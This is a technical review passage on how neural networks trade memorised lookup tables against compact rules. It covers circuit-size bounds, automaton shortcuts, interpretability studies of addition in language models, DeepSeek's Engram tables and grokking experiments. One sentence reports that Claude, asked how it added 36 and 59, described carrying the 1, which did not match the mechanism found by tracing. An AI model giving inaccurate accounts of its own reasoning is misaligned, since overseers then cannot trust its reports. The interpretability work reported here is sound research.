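A small circuit can approximate a network with a small R. To build it, we delete most of the connections at random, keeping influential ones with higher probability, and scale up the remaining weights to compensate. Keeping about R²/ε² connections is enough to hold the error below ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, however large the original network. Replacing the remaining arithmetic with gates increases the size only by logarithmic factors.

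In the other direction, a small circuit can be converted into a network with a small norm. If −1 and 1 stand for the two values of a bit, AND is the smaller of its two inputs, OR is the larger, and NOT changes the sign. Each of these takes a few ReLU units, so R is at most roughly proportional to the number of gates, though this bound is somewhat larger for deep circuits. For inputs between the points where the circuit is defined, the network interpolates between nearby points.

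The two conversions do not quite match, because the first squares R. A circuit of s gates gives a norm of about s, but a norm of s guarantees only a circuit of about s² gates. Jacot calls the result optimal "within a power of 2", meaning that the number of gates may be squared. If the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising the norm might lead to one with a million.

For modular addition, this is too weak to rule out memorisation. The square of 90 is 8,100, which is more than the 5,000 or so gates that a random table of the same size needs. For the repeated hash, minimising the norm would exclude the step-by-step solution if we ignore the constants, because the square of 132,000 is about 1.7 × 10¹⁰, an eighth of the size of the unrolled program. More generally, Jacot expects a search for small circuits to do worse than a search for short programs when the running time is much greater than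 the length of the description.

| Measure | How running time counts | Cheaper solution for the repeated hash |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | not at all | program |
| Levin's Kt | its logarithm | program |
| KT | one unit per step | table |
| Circuit size | one copy of the hardware per step | table |
| Musat's norm, with loops | not at all | program |
| Jacot's norm, without loops | as for circuit size, up to squaring | table |

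In Jacot's norm, the importance of each weight depends on all the others, so ordinary weight decay reduces a different norm. Jacot's norm also increases when a function's output changes abruptly with its input, so it measures a mixture of circuit size and smoothness. The smoothness part resembles the preference for low frequencies that Belrose emphasises, and it could give some functions a large norm even though their circuits are small.

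The theorem applies to functions for which the number of gates needed to reach an error of ε grows faster than 1/ε². Jacot calls them "harder than Monte Carlo" because averaging random samples reaches that error with about 1/ε² samples. Jacot estimates an exponent of about 18, rather than 2, from the rate at which language models improve with more data, so halving the error would take roughly 260,000 times as many gates. For functions this hard, an average of several functions is not much harder to approximate than the functions themselves. Minimising circuit size is normally a search through unrelated circuits, but this property makes it more like finding the bottom of a single valley, which gradient descent does well.

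### The minimum and what training finds

Both theorems describe the network with the smallest possible norm, which training may not find. Musat works out what would happen if training minimised the error, measured in bits, plus a penalty proportional to the norm. Each unit of norm corresponds to one nonzero weight, or about log₂ K bits of program. If the penalty per unit is close to that value, the network that minimises this total compresses the data almost as well as the best combination of a program and a list of its errors. The right penalty therefore depends on how complex the task is, which nobody knows in advance.

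No algorithm can find this minimum in every case, because the minimum norm determines program length to within a factor that approaches 1, and no algorithm can compute program length even that accurately. Gradient descent does not search exhaustively, and Musat's theorem does not establish where gradient descent ends up.

The result also doesn't imply that short programs occupy a large share of the weight settings, as Bushnaq's second conjecture requires. Musat considers looped networks of increasing size whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the chance of getting a network with a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost every network is too sparse to produce any output. Sampling weights this way therefore almost never produces the networks that the theorem covers, though Musat leaves open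 whether sampling in the first case could still favour short programs in some other way.

Assigning probabilities to functions directly from their minimum norm does not work either. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions with program length K, and Solomonoff's prior halves the weight for each bit, which is just enough to keep the total finite. The minimum norm of these functions is only K/log₂ K, so if the weight is divided by a constant for each unit of norm, the weights shrink too slowly and their sum is infinite.

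Jacot also leaves the behaviour of gradient descent to future work, but reports early signs that training learns one part of a circuit at a time. If that is right, training could find a large circuit without searching through all circuits of that size, provided that each part reduces the error by itself or is correlated with the final answer. Furman similarly suggests that networks build programs in stages. If they do, a table that immediately helps with a few examples could appear before a more compact rule whose parts are useful only in combination.

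## Tables, shortcuts and algorithms found in trained networks

A table, a rule that works up to some bound and an algorithm that works at every length can all score perfectly on ordinary test inputs. To tell them apart, researchers can test the network on inputs outside the training range, where a table or a bounded rule should fail. They can also change the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) and check whether the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts.

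### Shallow solutions to step-by-step tasks

Finite automata make a convenient test because the natural way to simulate one is with a loop. An automaton has a fixed set of states, and each input symbol moves it from one state to the next. Parity, for example, needs two states. Liu and colleagues asked how a transformer with a few layers could simulate an automaton on a much longer input. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length. They also want its width to grow only polynomially, which rules out a table of all possible inputs.

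One kind of shortcut exists for every automaton. The network works out what each stretch of input would do to every possible state, instead of tracking the state. For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor of three rooms, where the symbols L and R mean a step left or right and a wall stops the robot at each end. R sends rooms 1, 2 and 3 to rooms 2, 3 and 3. Two Rs in a row send all three rooms to room 3, and R followed by L sends them to rooms 1, 2 and 2. Combining these two results shows that RRRL leaves the robot in room 2 wherever it started. Each round of combining doubles the length covered, so 100 symbols take seven rounds instead of 100 steps. The network's width depends on the number of states, not on the length of the input.

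Every round performs the same operation, so a short program can describe the whole family of networks. Each network, however, can handle inputs only up to a fixed length. If a round takes one layer, a seven-layer network covers 128 symbols, and each doubling of the length requires another layer.

Many automata have shortcuts whose depth does not grow with input length. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem, from 1965, shows that an automaton can be broken into simple components, much as a whole number can be broken into primes. For a large class called solvable automata, the components are counters that wrap around and memory cells that hold the last value written. A single transformer layer can implement either, using attention to add up the relevant symbols for a counter or to find the most recent write for a memory cell. The total number of layers then depends only on the number of states, although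 the width can grow exponentially with that number. The corridor needs only two layers for any number of rooms if the transformer has one added operation, because attention can find the robot's last contact with a wall and the steps since then give its position.

Some automata probably have no constant-depth shortcut. One example has 60 states, the even permutations of five objects. If transformers of constant depth and polynomial width could track its state at every input length, TC0 would equal NC1, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates can solve. Theorists expect the two classes to differ.

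### What training found

Liu and colleagues then trained networks modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, to report an automaton's state after each symbol of a random 100-symbol input. The networks saw at most a million of the at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs during training, so they could not have relied on a table of whole inputs. For each of the 19 automata, including two based on permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new inputs of the same length. The more complex automata needed deeper networks.

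The best results from 20 runs show that gradient descent can find such solutions, but not that it usually does. Training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as it continued. In a network trained on the corridor task, Liu and colleagues found attention heads (units that move information between positions) that detected contacts with the left or right wall, as in the two-layer construction. They do not claim to have worked out how the rest of that network operates or which shortcuts the other networks use.

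For parity, the errors are more informative. The constructed shortcut counts the 1s and looks up the count in a small table. A network that learned this table from examples should fail on counts that were rare in its training data. Only about 40 in a million random 100-bit strings contain 70 or more 1s. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s in the test strings, accuracy fell, and they traced the failures to counts that were rare or missing in training.

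Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training, possibly because the later positions never appeared in training. Randomly shifting the positions during training removed that difficulty and improved accuracy, but did not make it perfect. The parity networks therefore seem to contain a rule that includes a table and works only up to some length. Shaw and colleagues' parity transformers, described earlier, failed in a similar way.

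LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that apply the same weights at every step, had perfect accuracy on all of these parity tests. So did a transformer that wrote down each state before computing the next and whose attention was biased towards recent tokens. This transformer reuses all its weights for every token it writes, so it can run the loop without unrolling it. Judging by tests of finite length, its solution and the LSTMs' come closest to a general algorithm of those in these experiments. A transformer can thus learn a bounded shortcut or a loop, depending largely on whether training makes it produce the intermediate steps.

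Learning the shortcut also requires more information from the training data. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the intermediate states during training on permutations of five objects, transformers often failed to find a good solution, while LSTMs still did well.

### Addition as a collection of heuristics

Language models mostly learn arithmetic from ordinary text, which makes their methods harder to guess. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, on problems such as 226 − 68. They kept every number small enough to fit in one token, which in Llama 3 means at most 1,000.

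The researchers used activation patching to find the components that matter. While the model computes 226 − 68, they replace one component's activations with those from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the probability of 158 falls, or that of 38 rises, the component matters. They found that a few attention heads matter, and that these copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. Most of the MLP layers, which process each position separately, also matter. With all other components fixed at their average activations, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer. In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

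Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that a person can recognise. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers. Others respond to features of a single number, such as whether it is even. No neuron determines the answer alone, but their effects add up. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those that end in 8. Only 158 has its score raised by all three.

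Nikankin and colleagues then sorted the neurons automatically, assigning a neuron to a heuristic if the problems that most activated the neuron overlapped enough with the problems the heuristic should cover. They could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Switching off all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. In a second model, Pythia-6.9B, they chose neurons for each problem from all the heuristics that covered it. Switching off 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

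Such a collection of heuristics is much smaller than a table of sums. There are 501,501 ways to add two non-negative integers and get at most 1,000, and the model handles most of them with a few thousand neurons. The collection is best described as an approximate rule that holds up to a bound, rather than an exact algorithm, because the model still makes mistakes. Slightly more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the right answer a little less support, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics.

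The heuristics also developed gradually. In Pythia, the heuristics explained most of the model's arithmetic after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, the earliest point at which it showed some skill at arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced. They caution that people chose the categories of heuristics, and that models which split numbers into single digits may work differently.

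### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more unified account of two of the same models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and of Llama 3.1 8B. They find that these models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, for example, all numbers with the same last digit are at the same point.

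Adding numbers then means adding angles, as on a clock. To compute 36 + 59 on the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324° after removing full turns. These angles add up to 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the position of 95. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, because 100 is a multiple of all four periods, but they have different positions on the line.

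Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this helix by fitting one to the activations and patching the fitted values into a run on a different problem. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Patching in the real activations raised it by 8.34, and patching in a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations entirely.

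Later in the network, the activations at the position where the answer appears match the helix for the sum. Layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J build this helix, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. The model can solve 80% of the problems with about 1% of the neurons. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to those neurons with a formula made of straight lines and waves with the four periods, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

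The researchers could not isolate the central step, in which the helices for a and b become the helix for a + b. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The evidence for the a + b helix was also weaker in Llama 3.1, the most accurate of the three models. Llama 3.1 got 98.0% of answers correct, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a compact rule, rotation, that could work for numbers of any size, but their experiments covered only numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.

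### A table for last digits

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLP layers, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced which others on a given problem, then tested the result by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

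The trace contains two parallel paths. One works with approximate sizes and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other handles last digits exactly. In that path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Lindsey and colleagues call the features for pairs of digits "lookup table" features. A table of last digits has 100 rows with ten possible answers each, or about 330 bits, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 takes about 76,000 bits. The smaller table also works for numbers of any length, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers. The method taught in schools uses the same table but adds carrying. Haiku uses the path for approximate sizes instead of carrying, and the experiment does not establish how well that path, and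 therefore the whole method, works beyond two digits.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year of publication. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The table is closer to a subroutine that other parts of the model can use than to a stored list of answers to written sums, which would not carry over to citations.

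When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, which did not match the mechanism that tracing had found. The tracing method relies on an imperfect substitute model, and the researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

These accounts of addition conflict less than they seem to. A neuron whose activity rises and falls with period 10 as the sum increases is most active for sums with one particular last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this neuron as reading from a circle, while Nikankin and colleagues would assign it to a heuristic about last digits. Nikankin and colleagues also accept that such periodic features matter, though they think the features are only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say that rotation could be one of several methods a model uses.

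It is still unclear how the model turns the positions of a and b into the position of a + b. It has a compact rule for this step if its neurons combine sines and cosines, or a small table if separate features cover pairs of digits, as in Haiku. Testing the model's answers cannot distinguish the two, because both would give the same last digits. Different models may also use different methods.

### Tables built in on purpose

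In the networks described so far, any tables arose through training. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a module that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to build tables into the design instead. Engram is meant for names and stock phrases, whose meaning hardly depends on the wider text. An ordinary transformer can take several layers to process such a phrase. In one published example, the activations at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represent the country in the first three layers, the royal title in the next two, and Diana herself only in the sixth.

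At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens, after merging variants such as upper and lower case. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, too many for a table with a row for each. Engram therefore uses a hash function to turn each sequence into a row number, and unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. To help distinguish them, it uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table. Two sequences that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the other seven. Engram joins the 16 retrieved rows end to end to form a vector e.

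The model then computes how much of e to use. Let h be its current activations, which reflect the earlier text, and let k be the result of multiplying e by a learned matrix, so that k has the same length d as h. After rescaling both vectors to a standard size, the model computes a gate

α = σ(h·k / √d),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A second learned matrix turns e into the information to be added, and α multiplies it. If the retrieved rows do not fit the context, α is close to 0 and they have little effect. The stored rows are a table in the strict sense, but how much they contribute depends on a computation over the preceding text.

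### Dividing a fixed budget

The baseline in these experiments is a mixture of experts, a transformer that contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Most of its parameters are therefore inactive for any given token, as are most of a table's, because the model reads only a few rows per token. Cheng and colleagues could therefore move inactive parameters from experts to tables while keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed.

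The larger models in this experiment had 9.9 billion parameters, of which 993 million were active for each token. Giving 20–25% of the inactive parameters to tables worked best. It lowered the loss (the error in predicting the next token) from 1.7248 to 1.7109, which means the model gave the correct token about 1.4% more probability on average. The best share was about the same for models with 5.7 billion parameters.

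Models with about 60% of their inactive parameters in tables still performed roughly as well as models with experts alone. Giving even more to tables made them worse. As the share approaches 100%, a model loses the experts that respond to context, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that memory cannot replace computation in that range. This is expected, since a table indexed by two or three tokens has no row for a question that depends on a whole paragraph.

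They then trained two larger models, each with 26.7 billion parameters (3.8 billion active), on 262 billion tokens. One had 55 experts to choose from instead of 72 and used the freed parameters for tables.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and tables |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts, many about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
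| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Surprisingly, a store of short phrases hardly improved the recall of obscure facts but raised a reasoning score by five points. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the tables leaving later layers free for other computation. The activations in the fifth layer of the model with tables most resembled those around the twelfth layer of the model without them. If this explanation is right, tables help largely because they save some of the few sequential steps available to a shallow circuit.

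When the researchers switched off the tables in a trained model, it kept 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. This indicates where the model had stored its facts, but not that facts need a table, since a separate model without tables did almost as well on TriviaQA. Switching off a component that the rest of the network has learned to rely on also exaggerates how much that component adds.

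### Successors and smaller tests

Two groups that set out to improve on Engram also trained the original design for comparison. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) fills the tables with activations from an existing language model, which is run once over millions of common phrases. The stored activations stay fixed while the new model trains. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds each entry from a shared set of components, so a row stores only how much of each component to use. Each component also has its own gate, so a model could keep the financial meaning of "the bank" and suppress the one about rivers. The figures below are average scores on each group's own tests.

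| Experiment | Size without tables | No tables | Engram | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory Grafting* | 0.92 billion | 45.62 | 45.03 | 46.98 |
| *Memory Grafting* | 2.8 billion | 51.95 | 52.43 | 53.86 |
| Yang and colleagues | 340 million | 48.10 | 49.06 | 49.82 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 billion | 55.61 | 55.81 | 55.80 |

In these tests, Engram's effect ranges from a slight loss to a gain of about one point, well short of the five-point gain on reasoning. Yang and colleagues increased the total number of parameters, adding 2 billion in tables to a billion-parameter model, but its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. On the hardest test of finding information in a long text, its score fell from 25.7% to 16.6%. These models are much smaller than DeepSeek's and were trained on less text, so the results do not refute the original ones, but they suggest that the benefits for reasoning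 depend on scale or design details.

DeepSeek (2026) released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a commercial model that uses Engram, to customers in September 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes tables with 196 billion parameters and extends the lookups to sequences of four tokens. vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, lists another 552 billion parameters for the rest of the network. Tables therefore make up about 26% of the model's parameters, close to the best share in the small experiments.

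The tables store much of this model's information about obscure subjects. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting them all to zero lowers the model's accuracy on PopQA from 52.4% to 15.6%. Its answers are still well formed, but the facts are wrong. For a question about who wrote the novel *The Pianoplayers*, one of the gates is 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers". A row that matters in one sentence can also have almost no effect in another. One measure of the gates' strength for the phrase "a good" is 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

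Chen and colleagues also measured how precisely the rows need to be stored. Cutting each number from 8 bits to about 1 lowers the PopQA score by 3.9 points, and the loss is greatest for the least popular subjects. With about 3 bits, the loss is only 0.15 points. Those 3 bits per number are close to the 3.5 bits of random data that language models can memorise per weight, although the two experiments measure different things.

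### The price of storage and of computation

Once training is over, a larger table requires almost no extra computation. Cheng and colleagues enlarged Engram's tables from about 258,000 slots to 10 million while keeping the number of rows read per token fixed, and the loss fell steadily as the tables grew. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from cheap memory before the network needs them. With this arrangement, a table of 100 billion parameters slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8%.

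Circuit size is a poor measure of the resources a lookup table uses, because a loop-free circuit needs gates for the whole table even if an input uses only a few rows. KT complexity is a better measure because its machine can go directly to the part of the stored description it needs. But KT counts a stored bit the same as a step of computation, whereas in Engram, adding a row to memory takes far fewer resources than adding a step that every token has to go through.

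Tables take more resources during training, because their rows have to be learned from examples. *Memory Grafting* reports that Engram trained less efficiently once tables held more than 70% of the parameters. Copying the rows from an existing model avoids much of this work, but only because someone has already trained that model.

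## When training replaces memorised answers with a rule

A network that answers from a stored table may be only partway through its training. In 2021 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic tables with some entries held back. The networks soon answered every training example correctly but failed on the missing entries. Much later in training, with no new data, their accuracy on those entries rose to nearly 100%. Power's group named this delayed improvement grokking. It has become a standard test case for studying when training favours a rule over a table, because the same network relies first on a table and then on a rule.

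### The rule for addition modulo 113

Many of these experiments use modular addition, often with the modulus 113, the example used earlier to compare the sizes of a table and a circuit. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained one-layer transformers on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested them on the rest. In one run picked at random, the network had fitted its training pairs by step 200. Its error on the other pairs started to fall only at about step 3,500, and it generalised well by step 6,000.

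Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the rule that such networks end with. Like the language models that add by rotation, the network places numbers on several circles and adds their angles. On circle k, the number a sits at k·a/113 of a full turn. The network then gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over a few values of k. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37. Since 150 − 37 = 113, every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. For the wrong answer 38, the cosine is 0.998 on the circle with k = 1, which hardly counts against it, but −0.61 on the circle with k = 40. A few circles together are enough to separate the right answer from all the others.

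The same few angles give the correct answer for every pair, including pairs left out of training. They do not work for any other modulus, so the network has learned one finite function rather than a general program for modular addition.

### Why weight decay can favour the rule

Training continues to change a network after its accuracy reaches 100%, because the error also depends on how confident the answers are. Higher scores for the right answers lower the error further, but they usually require larger weights, which weight decay pushes down. Training therefore minimises

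error + (α/2)·(weight norm)²,

where α is the strength of the weight decay. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm.

One explanation of grokking requires that a network can hold both a table of memorised answers and a rule, that the rule is more efficient, and that the network learns the rule more slowly. The network therefore learns the table first, and training can later reduce the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the table.

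The researchers tested this explanation in a simulation with two ready-made tables, one correct for all inputs and the other only for the training inputs. Training could adjust only how strongly each table contributed. The simulation reproduced the delay. When the researchers made the fully correct table less efficient than the other, the error on new inputs never fell, and when both strengthened equally fast, there was no delay. The explanation therefore doesn't depend on whether the part that generalises is a rule or a complete table.

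Each new example adds to what a lookup table must store, while a rule that already gives the right answer does not have to change. Varma and colleagues therefore concluded that the table should be more efficient below some critical dataset size, and the rule more efficient above it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at a given level of confidence each memorised example adds 1 to the squared weight norm, while the rule adds 1,000 regardless of the number of examples. The table then adds half as much as the rule for 500 examples and three times as much for 3,000. The two are equal at 1,000 examples, which is the critical size. Doubling α doubles both penalties, so the critical size stays the same.

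If 20 of the 3,000 examples are exceptions to the rule, and the rule and a table of exceptions use separate weights, the total for both is 1,020, still far less than for a table of all the examples. If a second rule that covered the exceptions added 300 to the total for the first rule, it would be worthwhile only if there were more than 300 exceptions.

### Retraining on less data

Varma and colleagues measured separately how large a norm networks need to produce a given score by memorising and by using the rule with circles. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that almost all of their scores came from the rule. The memorising networks needed a larger norm for the same score as the number of examples grew, while the other networks showed no such trend. The norms varied a lot between runs in both groups, and a few of the memorising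 networks needed a smaller norm than some that used the rule.

The explanation also predicted that a network that has already learned the rule should go back to memorising if its training continues on few enough examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs and then continued with a small subset. The networks kept answering the subset correctly, but when it was below a certain size, their accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. As predicted, the drop was sharp and came at nearly the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. The researchers call this ungrokking, and they found it on other arithmetic tasks too. It differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks train on new material, because the subset contained no new examples.

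Near the critical size, a network can contain both a table and a rule. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six networks ended with only partial accuracy on new pairs. Another, trained on 1,532 examples, stayed near 55% for ten million steps before reaching 100%.

The critical size also depends on the network's starting weights. Networks that already had the rule kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same level. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept. Comparing efficiencies can indicate which solution has the lower total, but training may not reach that solution.

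### Holding the weight norm fixed

If the rule is more efficient, the norm should fall as the rule replaces memorised answers. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the norm in small networks trained on modular addition and division. Of 20 runs with recorded norms, 14 had a clear delay between memorising and generalising. The norm fell in all 14, to a median of 0.42 times its value at memorisation, with the middle half of the ratios between 0.31 and 0.54. Since the penalty depends on the squared norm, it is about 82% lower at a ratio of 0.42.

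Weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. With the common values η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the norm would fall to 42% of its starting value in about 870 steps if nothing else changed the weights. Doubling λ would halve that time. In Kataria's runs, however, doubling λ shortened the time to generalise by only about 36%, so the time to generalise does not depend on shrinkage alone.

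*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that changing the type of unit alters how fast the norm falls but not the norm at which a network generalises. This suggests a threshold, though the norm might just happen to reach that level when the rule takes over. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Their networks, trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 59, generalised at a norm of about 54.6 when left alone. The researchers then let each network memorise and rescaled its weights after every subsequent step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6.

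| Norm held at | Median steps until the network generalised |
|---|---|
| 0.85 × usual value | 1,492 |
| 1.00 × usual value | 4,077 |
| 1.15 × usual value | 13,426 |
| 1.30 × usual value | 27,925 |

Each row covers 16 networks. At a multiple of 1.30, a few had not generalised when the experiment stopped at 30,000 steps, so the last figure is slightly too low. Up to a multiple of about 1.25, each increase of 0.1 roughly doubled the delay before generalisation. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely made little difference.

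At least in this range, a high norm delays learning the rule but does not prevent it, so a network does not have to reach a particular norm before it can generalise. Anyone who stopped training at 20,000 steps would have concluded that it does, as Truong and colleagues did in an earlier report.

The result is consistent with the efficiency account but changes the norm's role in it. Even when the total norm is fixed, moving some of it from the table to the more efficient rule raises the scores and lowers the error. At a high norm, the memorised answers may already have such high confidence that little error remains to drive this change. That would explain the long waits, but the experiment did not test it.

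The link between norm and timing also depends on the network's design. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, so making the earlier weights larger no longer makes the outputs larger. In one such transformer, Truong and colleagues found no single norm that controlled the timing. When they removed the normalisation, the exponential delay returned and was about twice as steep. The total weight norm of a large language model is therefore unlikely to show how close the model is to replacing memorised answers with a rule.

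### Whether the table comes first

Some networks learn the rule without memorising first, even though they have room for the table. Song and Ye found this in small transformers trained on modular division. They measured how long each size of network took to generalise, and how long it took to memorise the same number of random answers. The time to memorise depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the answers filled. According to their fitted curve, memorising takes about 3,100 passes through the data if the answers fill half the capacity, and about 21 if they fill a twentieth.

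Larger networks memorise much faster. For each of ten prime moduli, a consistent delay between memorising and generalising first appeared near the network size at which memorising became the faster of the two. The delay typically appeared at a size about 32% smaller than this comparison predicted.

Song and Ye extrapolated their curves and predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no size of network would memorise first in every run. The boundary was approximate, since some sizes still showed a consistent delay between memorising and learning the rule at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. With that many examples, networks of any size can learn the rule as fast as they memorise. Efficiency can explain which solution survives, but the relative speed of memorising and learning the rule determines whether a network forms a lookup table first. A network that shows no delay may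 still have learned a rule.

### When more examples slow learning down

In Kataria's experiments, doubling the share of pairs used for training made networks generalise about four times sooner, while doubling network width made them generalise only about 1.2 times sooner. These results do not establish that more data always makes networks learn the rule sooner.

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) describes a task on which networks can take longer to generalise when given more training data. Transformers read two five-letter strings and fill in a six-by-six grid of scores for how well the strings match. A fixed formula determines each score from its neighbours. Among datasets large enough for the networks to generalise, an intermediate size needed the fewest training steps, and larger ones needed more. The networks showed no such slowdown on three-digit multiplication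 when they gave the product directly.

In another test, the researchers added four random bits to every answer. A network could learn these bits only by memorising them. With many examples, the networks learned the whole grid before they learned the random bits, so they must have been learning the formula before they had finished memorising.

So and colleagues looked for a cause in a simpler task called Rule 90. It starts from a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell becomes 1 at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. In random rows, one neighbour alone gives no information about the cell's next value. But a small sample contains chance imbalances that make a single neighbour slightly informative, which may help training get started. These imbalances shrink as the sample grows.

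The researchers tested this by training on rows with 13 to 15 ones. In these rows, if one neighbour is 1, the other usually is too, so the cell will probably become 0. With large datasets, networks trained on these rows learned the rule in far fewer steps, even when tested on ordinary random rows. This supports the explanation for Rule 90, but the researchers have not measured similar clues in the grid task.

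These results are consistent with the idea of a critical dataset size, which concerns the solution training ends with, not how long it takes to get there. But they show that a short, efficient rule can be slow to learn when its parts are useless on their own, as with the parity of several bits.

### One rule, different numbers of neurons

Networks that learn the same rule can implement it in different ways. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 and varied how the error signal reached each neuron. With a standard method, the networks used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer to implement the rule. When the researchers made the error signals equally large for all neurons, the networks used about 254. They still added numbers as angles on circles, and their total weight norm changed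 by a few percent. Accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

The concentrated version stayed at or above 90% accuracy until 62% of its neurons had been deleted, smallest first, compared with 20% for the spread-out version. It also learned subtraction in 640 steps instead of 1,540, largely by using its spare neurons. The number of neurons in use is therefore a poor measure of a rule's circuit size.

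With some training methods, the network only memorised. Feedback alignment, which replaces part of the usual error signal with fixed random connections, fitted the training pairs, but accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 steps. Such a signal can maintain weights that do not affect the training answers and that weight decay would otherwise remove. Weight decay therefore favours the rule only if the rest of the training method does not counteract it.

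### Where a table is likely to remain

Training favours a lookup table when there are few cases to store. Below the critical size, the table needs smaller weights than the rule, and the retraining experiments show that a network may even lose a rule it already has. If most of the data follow a rule, the table only has to store the rare exceptions, so a network may well combine a rule with a small table.

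Weak regularisation, meaning little pressure towards small weights or other simple solutions, also makes a network more likely to keep its lookup table. Nearly all of Kataria's networks generalised within 150,000 steps when the weight decay strength was at least 1, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria suggests that memorising is a stable end state below some critical strength. The experiments with fixed norms are a reason for caution, because a long delay in generalising can look permanent if training stops too soon.

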